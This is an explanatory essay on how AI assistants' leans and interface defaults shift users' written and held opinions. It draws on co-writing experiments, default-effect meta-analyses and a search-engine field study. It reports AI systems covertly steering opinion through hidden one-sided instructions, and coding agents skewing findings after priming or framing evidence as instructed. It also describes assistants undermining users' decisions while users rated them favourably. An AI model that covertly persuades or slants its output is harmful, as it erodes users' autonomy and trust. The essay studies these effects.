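# How interface defaults and opinionated AI assistants shift users' judgment

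## What is being asked, and how influence on judgment is measured

AI assistants are programs built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. People use them to finish sentences, draft letters and reports, write code, get advice and analyse data. Much of this work has no single right answer, so someone has to choose which argument to make, which measure to use or what to recommend. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and AI safety study whether assistants change those choices, and how much any change depends on the way the output is delivered to the user.

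A company could build the same model into three different products for someone writing a short statement on whether social media is good for society. The first completes the person's sentences at the cursor, so the writer sees the model's ideas while still forming a sentence. The second has a button that produces a full draft, perhaps before the writer has any ideas at all. The third runs the model only after the person has finished writing, when their own reasons are already on the page, and has it generate questions about the weakest claim or the most likely objection. The question is whether these products affect the writer's judgment differently. Judgment is *preserved* when the outcome still depends on the person's own views and reasons, and *displaced* when the outcome follows the assistant regardless of those views and reasons.

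### Capability, lean and interface

People may follow a new assistant more often than they followed an old one because the new model gives better reasons, because it favours a side that more people like, or because its text appears somewhere harder to ignore. The first is a difference in *capability*, which is how well a model performs tasks. The second is a difference in *lean*, which is the side of an open question that an assistant favours. An assistant with a lean is an *opinionated assistant*. The third is a difference in *interface*, which is everything that determines when, where and how the model's output reaches the user, and how hard it is to reject.

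An AI assistant can favour one side without anyone intending it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) used a hidden instruction to make a model argue one side, but they point out that a model may also be opinionated by accident, and that its opinions may vary by user, product and context. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that priming coding agents, which write and run code on their own, with a belief shifted their findings towards that belief, even without a request for any particular result. An agent can also consistently favour certain options without being prompted to. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial in which expert analysts worked with an agent that favoured randomly chosen options. When the researchers gave the agent no side to favour, it picked the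 same five options in 91% of runs, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick.

That figure does not carry over to every task. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared agents with teams of human analysts on 174 methodological decisions and found that the agents did not converge on one standard analysis. Codex's choices were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied. Perhaps a model can be consistent on a few main choices and still vary in the details. The same paper shows that bias can appear in one part of the output and not in another. When told to frame the evidence as supportive, Claude Code complied almost completely in its written conclusions, but its estimated effects alone would suggest that the instruction had not biased the analysis.

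To isolate the influence of one factor, a researcher varies it and holds the other two fixed. This is fairly easy for the lean, as when Jakesch and colleagues kept the model and the editor and changed only the hidden instruction. Isolating the interface requires keeping the output the same while changing its presentation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) includes such a comparison. Summaries at the top of a results page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle did, but position made no such difference to people's intended behavior or policy support. Other comparisons isolate the interface less well. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* describes an autocomplete experiment in which biased suggestions moved opinions more than pre-written arguments did. But suggestions continue the writer's own sentence, which a prepared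 list cannot do, so the wording probably changed along with the presentation.

Capability is the hardest to isolate. The experiment would put a stronger model behind the same screen with the same lean, but a stronger model usually differs in other ways too. Its developers trained it on different data, and its unprompted leans may be different. A researcher has to measure these confounds or rule them out. The stronger model probably also argues better for whichever side the researcher assigns, but that is part of capability.

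### Defaults, suggestions and views

A *default* is what applies if the user does nothing, such as a setting that is already on, text already filled in or an option already ticked. An *inline suggestion* is text or code that the assistant shows at the cursor without being asked, and that the user can accept, edit or ignore. The editor that Jakesch and colleagues built sent a request to the model when the writer paused for three quarters of a second. Grey text began to appear, letter by letter, about a second and a half after the writer had stopped typing, and the writer could accept it one word at a time with the tab key.

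The setting that keeps inline suggestions switched on is a default, and so is a full draft, because every sentence the user leaves alone stays in. An inline suggestion is not a default, because it is left out if the writer keeps typing. Jakesch and colleagues still see a similarity, since defaults steer behaviour by making some choices more convenient, and a writing assistant may steer opinion by making some views easier to express than others. They call the assistant's influence *latent persuasion*.

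*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Experts show it too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without computer-aided detection. With the tool, the six most skilled readers became worse at finding difficult cancers. *Reactive Writers* (2026) argues that in writing, the pull of defaults, automation bias and the writer's feeling of still being in charge together make writers more likely to accept the assistant's text.

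If a writer can easily accept an assistant's suggestions, the text may say something the writer does not think. A person's *expressed view* is what their text says, and their *held view* is what they report believing when asked separately. Jakesch and colleagues measured the expressed view by having independent judges label each sentence of a post as saying that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. They measured the held view with a later survey, and avoided asking the central question right after the writing task so that participants would be less likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

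Measuring what people believed beforehand is also difficult, because a person who has just stated an opinion may feel bound to it. For that reason, Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the discussion. Even these recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) depending on which way the assistant leaned. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 writers first rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of their own. They then edited an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and separate readers rated both paragraphs without knowing which was which. This design records writers' views before they see any AI text, but it also means they have already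 done the thinking that an assistant might otherwise have pre-empted.

### The effect of the lean

Older research on reliance counts errors: how often people accept a wrong recommendation or override a right one. As Herdağdelen and colleagues note, this works only where a correct answer exists. On an open question there is no error to count, and what remains measurable is whether the choice would have been different had the assistant favoured the other side. Call the two options A and B. The *effect of the lean* is the share of people who choose A when the assistant leans to A, minus the share who choose A when it leans to B:

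effect = P(A | lean A) − P(A | lean B)

If 60% choose A under a lean to A and 40% under a lean to B, the effect is 20 percentage points. Many reports give an agreement rate instead, the share of decisions in which people went along with the assistant. The conversion is simple when chance assigns the leans and each side comes up half the time. Agreement then means choosing A in one half of the cases and B in the other, so the agreement rate *a* is

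a = ½ × P(A | lean A) + ½ × [1 − P(A | lean B)] = ½ + ½ × effect

and therefore

effect = 2a − 1

Agreement of 50% means no effect, 75% means an effect of 50 points, and 100% means an effect of 100 points. The 86% agreement that Herdağdelen and colleagues found among their analysts is an effect of 72 points. A rate below 50% would give a negative effect, meaning people on balance moved away from the assistant's side.

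The effect also gives a minimum for how often the lean determined the choice. For any given decision, a person would choose A under either lean, choose B under either lean, go with the lean, or go against it. The effect equals the share who go with the lean minus the share who go against it. An effect of 72 points therefore means that the coin toss settled the choice in at least 72% of decisions. If nobody went against the lean, the other 28% would have made the same choice under either lean, and half of them happened to agree with the assistant, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of agreement. The calculation cannot show which people belong to which group, because each person sees only one lean per decision.

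Measuring influence depends on random assignment, because people can agree with an assistant without being influenced by it. Suppose nine people in ten would choose A anyway, and an assistant favours A nine times in ten, regardless of who is asking. They will agree in 82% of cases even if the assistant has no influence. Campagner et al. (2026) drew on four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, and found agreement with the AI as high as 81% alongside varying degrees of influence. They conclude that measures of influence reveal dynamics that traditional measures of reliance miss.

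Some experiments instead measure how often people revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether an array of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed their answer in 32.7% of trials when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% when it matched. The gap of about 32 percentage points is evidence that the AI influenced answers people had already given. The effect of an assistant's lean on people who are still undecided is a separate quantity, and a smaller number in a study of this design may reflect the fact that people answered first more than it reflects a less persuasive assistant.

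Let E(c, i) be the effect of a lean when a model of capability c works through interface i. The question about design and capability is then how much E changes when only the interface changes, and how much when only the model changes. Any answer holds only for the models and interfaces compared, and comparing a small layout change with a leap of several model generations would be unfair. Model capability and interface design may also interact. For example, a better model might gain influence only when its text appears without the user asking for it. To detect this, an experiment would have to test at least two models, each with the same two interfaces.

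### Influence is not yet displacement

A large effect does not by itself show that anyone stopped thinking. Suppose an assistant points out that a measure of farm output ignores costs, and an analyst considers this, agrees and switches measures. The assistant changed the outcome, but the analyst still used judgment. If another analyst switches because the code for the new measure is already on the screen, that switch counts just as much toward the measured effect.

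An awkward case between them arises when both options are defensible and the assistant argues well for only one. A careful person may then be persuaded by whichever argument comes up, so chance decides the outcome even though the person weighed reasons. Arguably, the person did use judgment, but the assistant's lean determined which reasons they had to consider. It would help to know whether the person also resists weak arguments, and whether they keep their choice after hearing a good case for the other side. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the matter open for their own participants, who, they write, "were persuaded or went along".

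So researchers need other evidence alongside the effect. One source is the reasons people give, though these are hard to interpret, since a person who repeats the assistant's argument may have been convinced by it or may have no other reason to offer. Another is whether people are aware of being influenced, but self-reports of this can be badly misleading. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. The listing prices swayed experienced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it. Asking people whether an assistant influenced them therefore cannot replace random assignment, but it can show whether they noticed an influence that the experiment has already established.

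Checking is easier to observe, because a log can record whether a user asked for alternatives, tried the other option or took a position before the assistant did. Jakesch and colleagues recorded, down to the keystroke, what the model suggested, what the writer accepted and how long the writer paused. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such records. Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations and found that most help left people in control of their decisions. In the rare conversations that undermined a user's capacity to decide, users at first rated the exchange favourably, according to The Decoder's report *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*.

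### One model, many users

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the broadest reason to care about effects that look modest in any one person. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI takes over that labour and thought, the paper argues, both kinds of influence weaken, and people could lose them for good without any sudden seizure of power. It adds that even an AI that merely assists subtly guides what people create, and so affects culture. A lean shared by many users' assistants is one way such a loss of influence could happen. If half of all assistants leaned to A and half to B, their influences would largely cancel in the total. If all leaned to A, the share of people choosing A would rise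 by half the effect, so an effect of 20 points could turn 45% support into 55%. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility of such a shift in public opinion, and Herdağdelen and colleagues, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), warn of a false consensus among teams that all rely on one model. How much of this will happen is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and the evidence on coding agents shows that the same model does not always lean the same way. Outsiders also cannot easily check, because, as *Playing with the dials of belief* points out, they know little about how providers configure their assistants, how often they change the settings, or what the changes add up to across all users.

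## Why people keep defaults, and how large the effect is

Researchers were studying defaults long before anyone had to decide whether a coding agent should ask for approval before acting. Most of their work concerns organ donation, pensions, energy, food and shopping. In these areas, two groups can be offered the same options with only the default changed. The *default effect* is the resulting difference in what the groups choose.

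### Three explanations

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) describes three ways a default can influence a choice. The simplest is effort. Changing a default may mean finding a form or a menu and comparing the options, whereas someone who keeps the default only has to find it good enough. In Chile, people could once refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but the state later required a notarised statement. Such a rule can reduce refusals without changing anyone's opinion of organ donation.

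People may also read a default as advice. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and concluded that defaults work partly because they can reveal what policymakers think people should do. An employee whose firm enrols all new staff in a pension plan might reasonably infer that the firm considers saving wise. If this explanation is right, a default should have less effect when people distrust whoever set it, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment that found this.

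The third explanation is that people use the default as the reference point for judging the other options. They tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, so giving up a feature of the default hurts more than missing the same feature in an alternative. In another experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, arbitrarily labelling one policy option as the status quo made it more attractive.

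All three reasons for keeping a default could apply to a draft from an AI assistant. Rewriting the draft takes work, the user may assume that it follows the usual form for such letters, and cutting a finished paragraph can feel like a loss. Some writers call inline suggestions defaults, though strictly speaking the suggestions are not.

These explanations imply different things about users' judgment. A person who treats the default as expert advice is using it as evidence, which is sensible if the expert is competent and shares the person's goals. Someone who keeps the default because the option to change it is hard to find may disagree with it entirely. Making that option easier to find would help the second person but do little for the first.

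### Organ donors and the average default effect

The best-known figures come from a 2003 study by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can explain little of the 40-point gap. A third group had to choose without any default, and 79% of them agreed to donate. The gap therefore came mostly from the non-donor default, which lowered the share of donors by 37 points.

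The differences between European countries were larger still. In countries where people had to sign up, between 4% and 28% were on record as donors, compared with 86% in Sweden and at least 98% in the other countries where people had to opt out. As Jachimowicz and colleagues note, this comparison seems to have encouraged several countries to change their laws. But "consent" in the opt-out countries meant only that a person had not refused, so the figures include both willing donors and people who had never thought about it.

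Actual donations differed far less. After accounting for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. Families can often still object, and hospitals need the capacity for transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the field, treats presumed consent as one factor among many. Similarly, when a user leaves an AI-written paragraph unchanged, it shows that they did not override the default, but it is weak evidence of what they believe.

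Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people and found that making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points. If each option were randomly made the default half the time, this would mean that about 64% of people ended up with the default, and that the default determined the choice for at least 27% of everyone. The effect of an assistant's lean can be expressed and converted in the same way.

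The effect varied widely across studies. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were significantly negative. Defaults had larger effects in consumer choices and perhaps smaller ones in environmental choices. Two trained raters judged how much each study's design relied on effort, endorsement or the reference point. Endorsement and the reference point predicted larger effects, but effort did not. This is only weak evidence against the effort explanation, because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to opt out, which differs a great deal among real products.

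The effect of defaults may also vary with decision time. In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021), defaults that favoured the desired action had a larger advantage when decision times were short, and a trivial advantage or none when they were longer. The experiments did not test writing, but if the same holds for writing tools, a suggestion that appears mid-sentence would influence writers more than the same text offered at the end of the day's work.

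### Does the effect survive publication bias?

Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, an intervention that changes how options are presented without forbidding any or significantly changing the financial incentives. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An average of published results can be much too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive, statistically significant results, and small studies usually reach significance only when they happen to overestimate the effect.

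Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They combined several statistical corrections for missing results, giving most weight to those that best predicted the data. This lowered the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. In a separate reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

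Later work on behavioural interventions has had similar results. Tim Kaiser and colleagues combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and similar measures, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, according to an abstract in New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues made a similar adjustment and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (2026).

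Some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that effects still vary widely between nudges in the corrected models, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5. The models also assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Because 91% of the published estimates are positive, a symmetrical spread around zero would mean that a large number of negative estimates went unpublished. The same data would also fit a skewed spread, in which most nudges do almost nothing, a few have large effects and hardly any backfire.

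Replication Index also calculates that the *positive* effects average between 0.26 and 0.44 in the two corrected models. An average of only the positive values is always positive, even if as many nudges do harm as good, so this result supports the claim that some nudges work but gives no reason to expect that a new nudge will.

For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural interventions for government agencies. The units recorded all their results, so none were missing. The average nudge raised the target behaviour by 1.4 percentage points in 126 of these trials, which involved more than 23 million people, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals.

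The academic trials were smaller, with a median of 484 people per treatment against 10,006 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that an academic trial without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being written up and published. In the *Econometrica* version of their paper, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. For example, academics more often tested nudges in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

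Very little of this evidence is about defaults. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis, and the government units had tried them in only one trial because institutional constraints largely ruled them out. Maier and colleagues did not analyse defaults separately, but they did analyse "structure" interventions, which include defaults and other changes to how options are arranged. The corrected average for these interventions was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one.

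Szaszi and colleagues exempted defaults from their scepticism, and DellaVigna and Linos wrote that defaults tend to have larger effects. But both papers cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so their agreement adds no independent evidence. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how well that meta-analysis dealt with missing studies.

Jachimowicz and colleagues used trim and fill, a method that estimates missing results from gaps in the pattern of published ones. By this estimate, eight studies with *large* effects were missing, and adding them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. When Szaszi and colleagues applied trim and fill to nudges in general, the average fell to 0.08. This contrast is evidence in favour of defaults. Still, such tests are unreliable when results vary as much as these do, and the more demanding method that Maier and colleagues used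 might give a lower figure. It seems safe to conclude that defaults often change choices, and by more than a typical nudge. The 27-point average is much less certain, and it is a poor forecast for any particular product.

### Preference or inattention: the search engine experiment

These averages don't show why people stay with a default. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices, but its users might stay because they prefer it, find switching a nuisance, never think about it, or have never tried anything else. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026) designed a field experiment to separate these reasons. They recruited desktop users in the United States, installed a browser extension that logged searches, and followed 1,461 of them for two months. Nearly all used Google at the start.

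One group of Google users had to say which search engine they wanted as their default and then received instructions for setting it. This removed inattention and most of the effort of switching, yet Bing's share of their searches rose only from 0.7% to 1.9%. Most of these users evidently preferred Google, or believed they did.

A second group received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then chose again without payment. One dollar was enough to bring Bing's share to 31%, so many people hardly cared which search engine they used. Even $25 brought it only to 74%, because some people had a strong preference. Of those who switched for $10, a third stayed with Bing once the money stopped, because they had found it better than expected or had become used to it.

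The third group received $10 to switch to Bing for only two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back. After four weeks, Bing's share had settled at 40% in this group, compared with 22% in the second group. Both groups had experience of Bing, but only the second had to choose afterwards. Part of the gap is probably because more people accepted the two-day offer. But among people who kept to the deal, Bing's share after two months was still higher in the third group (46%) than in the second (35%). When Allcott and colleagues asked people in the third group why they were still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

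Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these differences. In simplified notation, the share of people who leave the default is

share leaving = (1 − φ) × S(Δ − k)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention to the choice, Δ is how much better the alternative seems to people in general, and k is the burden of switching. S(x) is the share of people whose personal attachment to the default is weaker than an advantage of x. If φ were 0.34 and half of the people who paid attention wanted to switch, 33% of all people would switch.

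Inattention (φ) and the cost of switching (k) both keep people where they are, but the experiment can separate them because inattention only matters for people who would like to move. Few Google users wanted Bing, so the tiny effect of making them choose mostly reflects the cost of switching, estimated at less than a cent per fortnight. Many people in the third group wanted Google back, so their failure to return is evidence of inattention. The estimate of φ was 34%.

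For some of the people paid $10 to use Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page, putting the worst at the top. They rated Bing lower and clicked on fewer results. But Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a fall of up to 9 points. So a marked drop in quality had less effect on which search engine people used than a change of default with no follow-up. This is one experiment on desktop search among paid survey participants, and it measured which product they used but didn't test what they came to believe.

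It also shows that asking people to choose has a limited effect if they know only one of the options. By the model's estimate, making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share by 39 percentage points and cost users $73 each per year, because many who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch. Making Bing the default at first and asking people to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and leave users about as well off as before. A writing tool could similarly switch suggestions off for a while, then ask users to choose once they have tried writing with and without them.

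### A simple model of checking

Choosing a search engine is a decision people can make once. A user of an AI assistant may face hundreds of small decisions a day about whether to look closely at what it has produced. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a user checks a suggestion when

q × L > c

where q is the chance, as the user sees it, that the suggestion is wrong or unwanted, L is the loss if it is, and c is the effort of checking. Let L be 10 and c be 1. With a weak model that errs 20% of the time, the expected loss from not checking is 0.20 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1, so the user checks. With a better model that errs 5% of the time, the expected loss is 0.5, and the user doesn't bother. If checks catch every error, none of the weak model's errors get through, and all of the better model's do.

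The user is right to trust the better model here. Checking the weak model took effort equivalent to a loss of 1 per suggestion, while trusting the better one leads to an average loss of 0.5. The user is better off overall, even though more errors end up in the finished work. This is a problem mainly if someone else bears part of the loss, or if the user wants the work to reflect their own thinking and has left this out of L.

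Now suppose a redesign cuts the effort of checking to 0.3, perhaps by showing the source beside each claim. The expected loss of 0.5 now exceeds that effort, so the user checks the better model too. A more capable model lowers the error rate q, while a better interface lowers the effort of checking c. The user stops checking when q falls below c/L, so the redesign lowers that threshold from 10% to 3%. A still better model, with an error rate of 2%, would go unchecked even with the redesign.

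In practice, an interface that displays a confidence score also changes q, and a more capable model might also lower c by producing work that is easier to check. Of the three explanations of default effects, effort is part of c, and endorsement lowers q because a user who takes the suggestion as expert advice thinks it less likely to be wrong. The reference point acts later, making a user reluctant to discard a suggestion even after checking it.

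The model also depends on people knowing how often the assistant errs. If a fluent style leads the user to believe that q is 0.05 when it is 0.20, the user stops checking and loses 2 per suggestion on average to save an effort of 1. There is some experimental evidence that people put in less effort with better AI models, but under the equation they should do this only if their estimate of q is about right.

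A check that catches only half of all errors is half as useful as one that catches them all. In the example with the better model and the easier check, the benefit falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is less than the effort of checking (0.3), so the user again doesn't check. Making checks easier therefore helps only if they still catch enough errors.

A more basic objection is that people may not weigh costs and benefits at all. Allcott and colleagues considered whether their inattentive users were sensibly ignoring a choice that didn't matter to them. If so, people who strongly preferred Google should have paid attention and switched back from Bing. Many did not, so Allcott and colleagues rejected this explanation. Users like these never consider whether to check, so cutting c from 1 to 0.3 may change nothing, and an interface would have to interrupt them to get them to check.

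The model fits worst on questions of value. A more capable assistant is more likely to be right about a date or a line of code, but its view on whether social media is good for society may be no closer to the user's. On such questions, q is the chance that the suggestion differs from what the user thinks. A user who has learned to trust the assistant on facts may apply the same low q to opinions. Opinions are also harder to check, because there is no source to look up and users have to work out what they think after already reading the assistant's answer.

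## Experiments with autocomplete set to favour one side

Studies of defaults record which option people end up with. When people accept a suggested sentence, they also present it as their own view, and may come to believe it. To test this, researchers give people a writing tool, secretly set its suggestions to favour one side, and compare the resulting texts. Later experiments also ask the writers for their own opinions.

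### Restaurant reviews

For *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos built a phone keyboard that suggested phrases learned from Yelp restaurant reviews. Most Yelp reviews are favourable, so the researchers trained it on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. Judges still found the phrases suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than the reviewer's actual words in 164 of 263 cases.

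The researchers then asked 38 people to write four reviews each on their own phones, two with suggestions skewed towards praise and two with suggestions skewed towards complaint. Annotators scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones, a gap about three-quarters as large as the effect of one extra star. Negative content did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" suggestions were mildly positive on average.

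Participants also rated each restaurant before and after writing about it. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after they wrote with positive suggestions and by 0.1 after they wrote with negative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The suggestions changed what participants wrote, but an experiment with 38 people could easily have missed a small change in their opinions of the restaurants.

Arnold and colleagues worried that some participants had written what they thought the experimenters wanted. The researchers had called the suggestions "shortcuts" to make them sound less like advice. But they also asked after every review how positive the shortcuts had been, and at least one participant seems to have realised that the researchers were interested in sentiment.

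Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive text encourages predictable writing*, later found that people who captioned images with suggestions wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system had not predicted. Bhat, Agashe and Joshi (2021), in *How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?*, ran a pilot study that offered writers positive or negative phrases inline. These studies did not show whether suggestions could change an opinion on a public issue. Someone reviewing a restaurant can check a suggestion against their memory of the meal, but many people have no comparable experience to draw on when they write about politics or technology.

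### The 2023 experiment on social media

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants saw a mock Reddit-style discussion page with a post asking whether social media is good for society, and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write without an assistant, 508 to write with an assistant that argued for social media, and 491 to write with one that argued against it.

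The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Before each request, the system placed a hidden line in front of the writer's text, asking the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This worked unless a writer argued strongly for the other side, in which case the model continued the writer's argument. The system therefore also inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence in favour of the assigned side.

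Without the second instruction, which ordinary autocomplete tools lack, the same model would probably have followed the writer's view when that view was firm. Even with both instructions, the model supported the intended side less often when the writer had begun the sentence. Judges labelled 86% of the full sentences it suggested as supporting that side, compared with 62% of the sentences that the writer began and the model finished.

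Suggestions appeared after a short pause in typing and kept growing until they were at least two sentences long. A person who paused before writing anything could therefore see two of the five required sentences on the screen. Anyone who disliked a suggestion could request another or keep typing.

### What people wrote and what they believed

A separate group of 500 judges labelled the 9,223 sentences in the replies. People without an assistant were slightly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad for society in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue in any given sentence that social media is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). Those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24).

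These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are best read as ratios of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Doubling the odds raises a 28% chance to about 44% and a 38% chance to about 55%, which are large increases but less than double the original percentages.

Jakesch and colleagues also scored each sentence as 1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued the opposite and 0 otherwise. Each assistant moved the average text's score about 0.29 away from the control group's, or half a standard deviation.

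The survey afterwards showed a smaller shift. When asked whether social media is good for society, 35% of the control group said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Over the whole range of answers, the favourable assistant moved responses by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant moved them by 0.19 in the other direction.

Each of these figures is a distance from people who wrote alone. The effect of the assistant's lean is the difference between the two assistants, so it is the sum of the two distances, roughly 0.4 standard deviations for the views people held and 1.0 for the views they expressed. The average default effect of 0.68 standard deviations that Jachimowicz and colleagues reported also compares opposite settings. On this comparison, a typical default changes people's choices less than the assistant changed what people wrote, but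 more than it changed what they believed. The comparison is loose, because a survey answer about society and a choice of pension plan are very different outcomes.

The text shifted more than twice as far as the survey answers, so some writers probably left sentences in their replies that they did not fully believe. But the gap may exaggerate this, because a single survey question measures an opinion less precisely than labels on several sentences do, and random error in a measure makes effects look smaller in standard deviations.

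### Did people accept suggestions to save time?

Most participants did not let the assistant write for them, although it offered a quick way to finish a task that took about six minutes and paid $1.50. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, wrote 25% jointly with the assistant, and accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four participants accepted no suggested text, and for one in ten the assistant wrote more than three-quarters of the reply.

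Jakesch and colleagues grouped people by writing time to see how much haste contributed to the effect. The assistant moved the text by 0.38 (0.31 to 0.45) on the scale from −1 to 1 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers concluded that convenience had added to the effect but could not explain all of it.

The conclusion seems right, but comparing fast and slow writers does not measure how much taking care helps, because accepting a suggestion saves typing. The same person might need five minutes to write alone and two with the assistant, so the fast group would contain many people who were fast *because* they had accepted a lot of slanted text. Someone who took longer may also have spent the time reading suggestions.

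People whose own views matched the assistant's accepted more of its text than people who disagreed, as one would expect if writers were using suggestions to express opinions they already had. However, participants recalled those opinions only afterwards, and a person who had accepted several sentences in favour of social media may have remembered being in favour all along.

### Who noticed the slant

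After the survey, participants rated whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed. Among those who held the opposite opinion, 30% disagreed and more than half agreed. Even when the assistant had argued against their own view, only 15% of participants said that it lacked expertise.

The question asks about reasonableness and balance together, and a person might find a suggestion reasonable without finding it balanced. The answers are therefore better evidence that few people objected to the suggestions than that few could have identified which side the suggestions took. Asking "Which side did the assistant favour?" would have better tested whether people could identify the side.

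Few people thought the assistant had affected them. About 34% of those who agreed with it said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. The first group had also accepted more of its text, so their answers were partly accurate. But a writer could use the assistant's wording for a point they already meant to make, and correctly say it had not changed their argument.

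### Objections to the 2023 experiment

Participants could have moved towards the assistant's side to please the researchers. Jakesch and colleagues reply that only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions when asked what the study was about, and that most had not noticed a slant. This is a good answer for the survey result, since people can hardly adopt a side on purpose without noticing which side it is. It is a weaker answer for the text participants wrote, because those who think the study is about writing assistants may feel obliged to use the one provided, and so repeat its slant without wanting to agree with it.

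The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant, so the groups with opinionated assistants differed from the control group both in having an assistant and in having one that took a side. If writing with any assistant made people more favourable to technology, for instance, the favourable assistant would appear more influential than it was, and the critical one less. The comparison between the two assistants avoids this problem because they differed only in their lean. Their groups moved in opposite directions, and the mere presence of an assistant cannot explain both shifts. A neutral group would have shown how much of each shift came from the assistant's lean.

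How far the result applies to ordinary tools depends on the strength of the slant. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong one to find out what such a system could do, including if someone deliberately abused it, and they accept that most deployed models will be less one-sided. *Reactive Writers*, a later paper with some of the same authors, defends the choice as an "analytic extreme" that makes the process easier to observe, and adds that any assistant has to choose some arguments and examples over others. Everyday tools may also take their direction from the user. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, for example, the models wrote from each person's rating, notes or paragraph.

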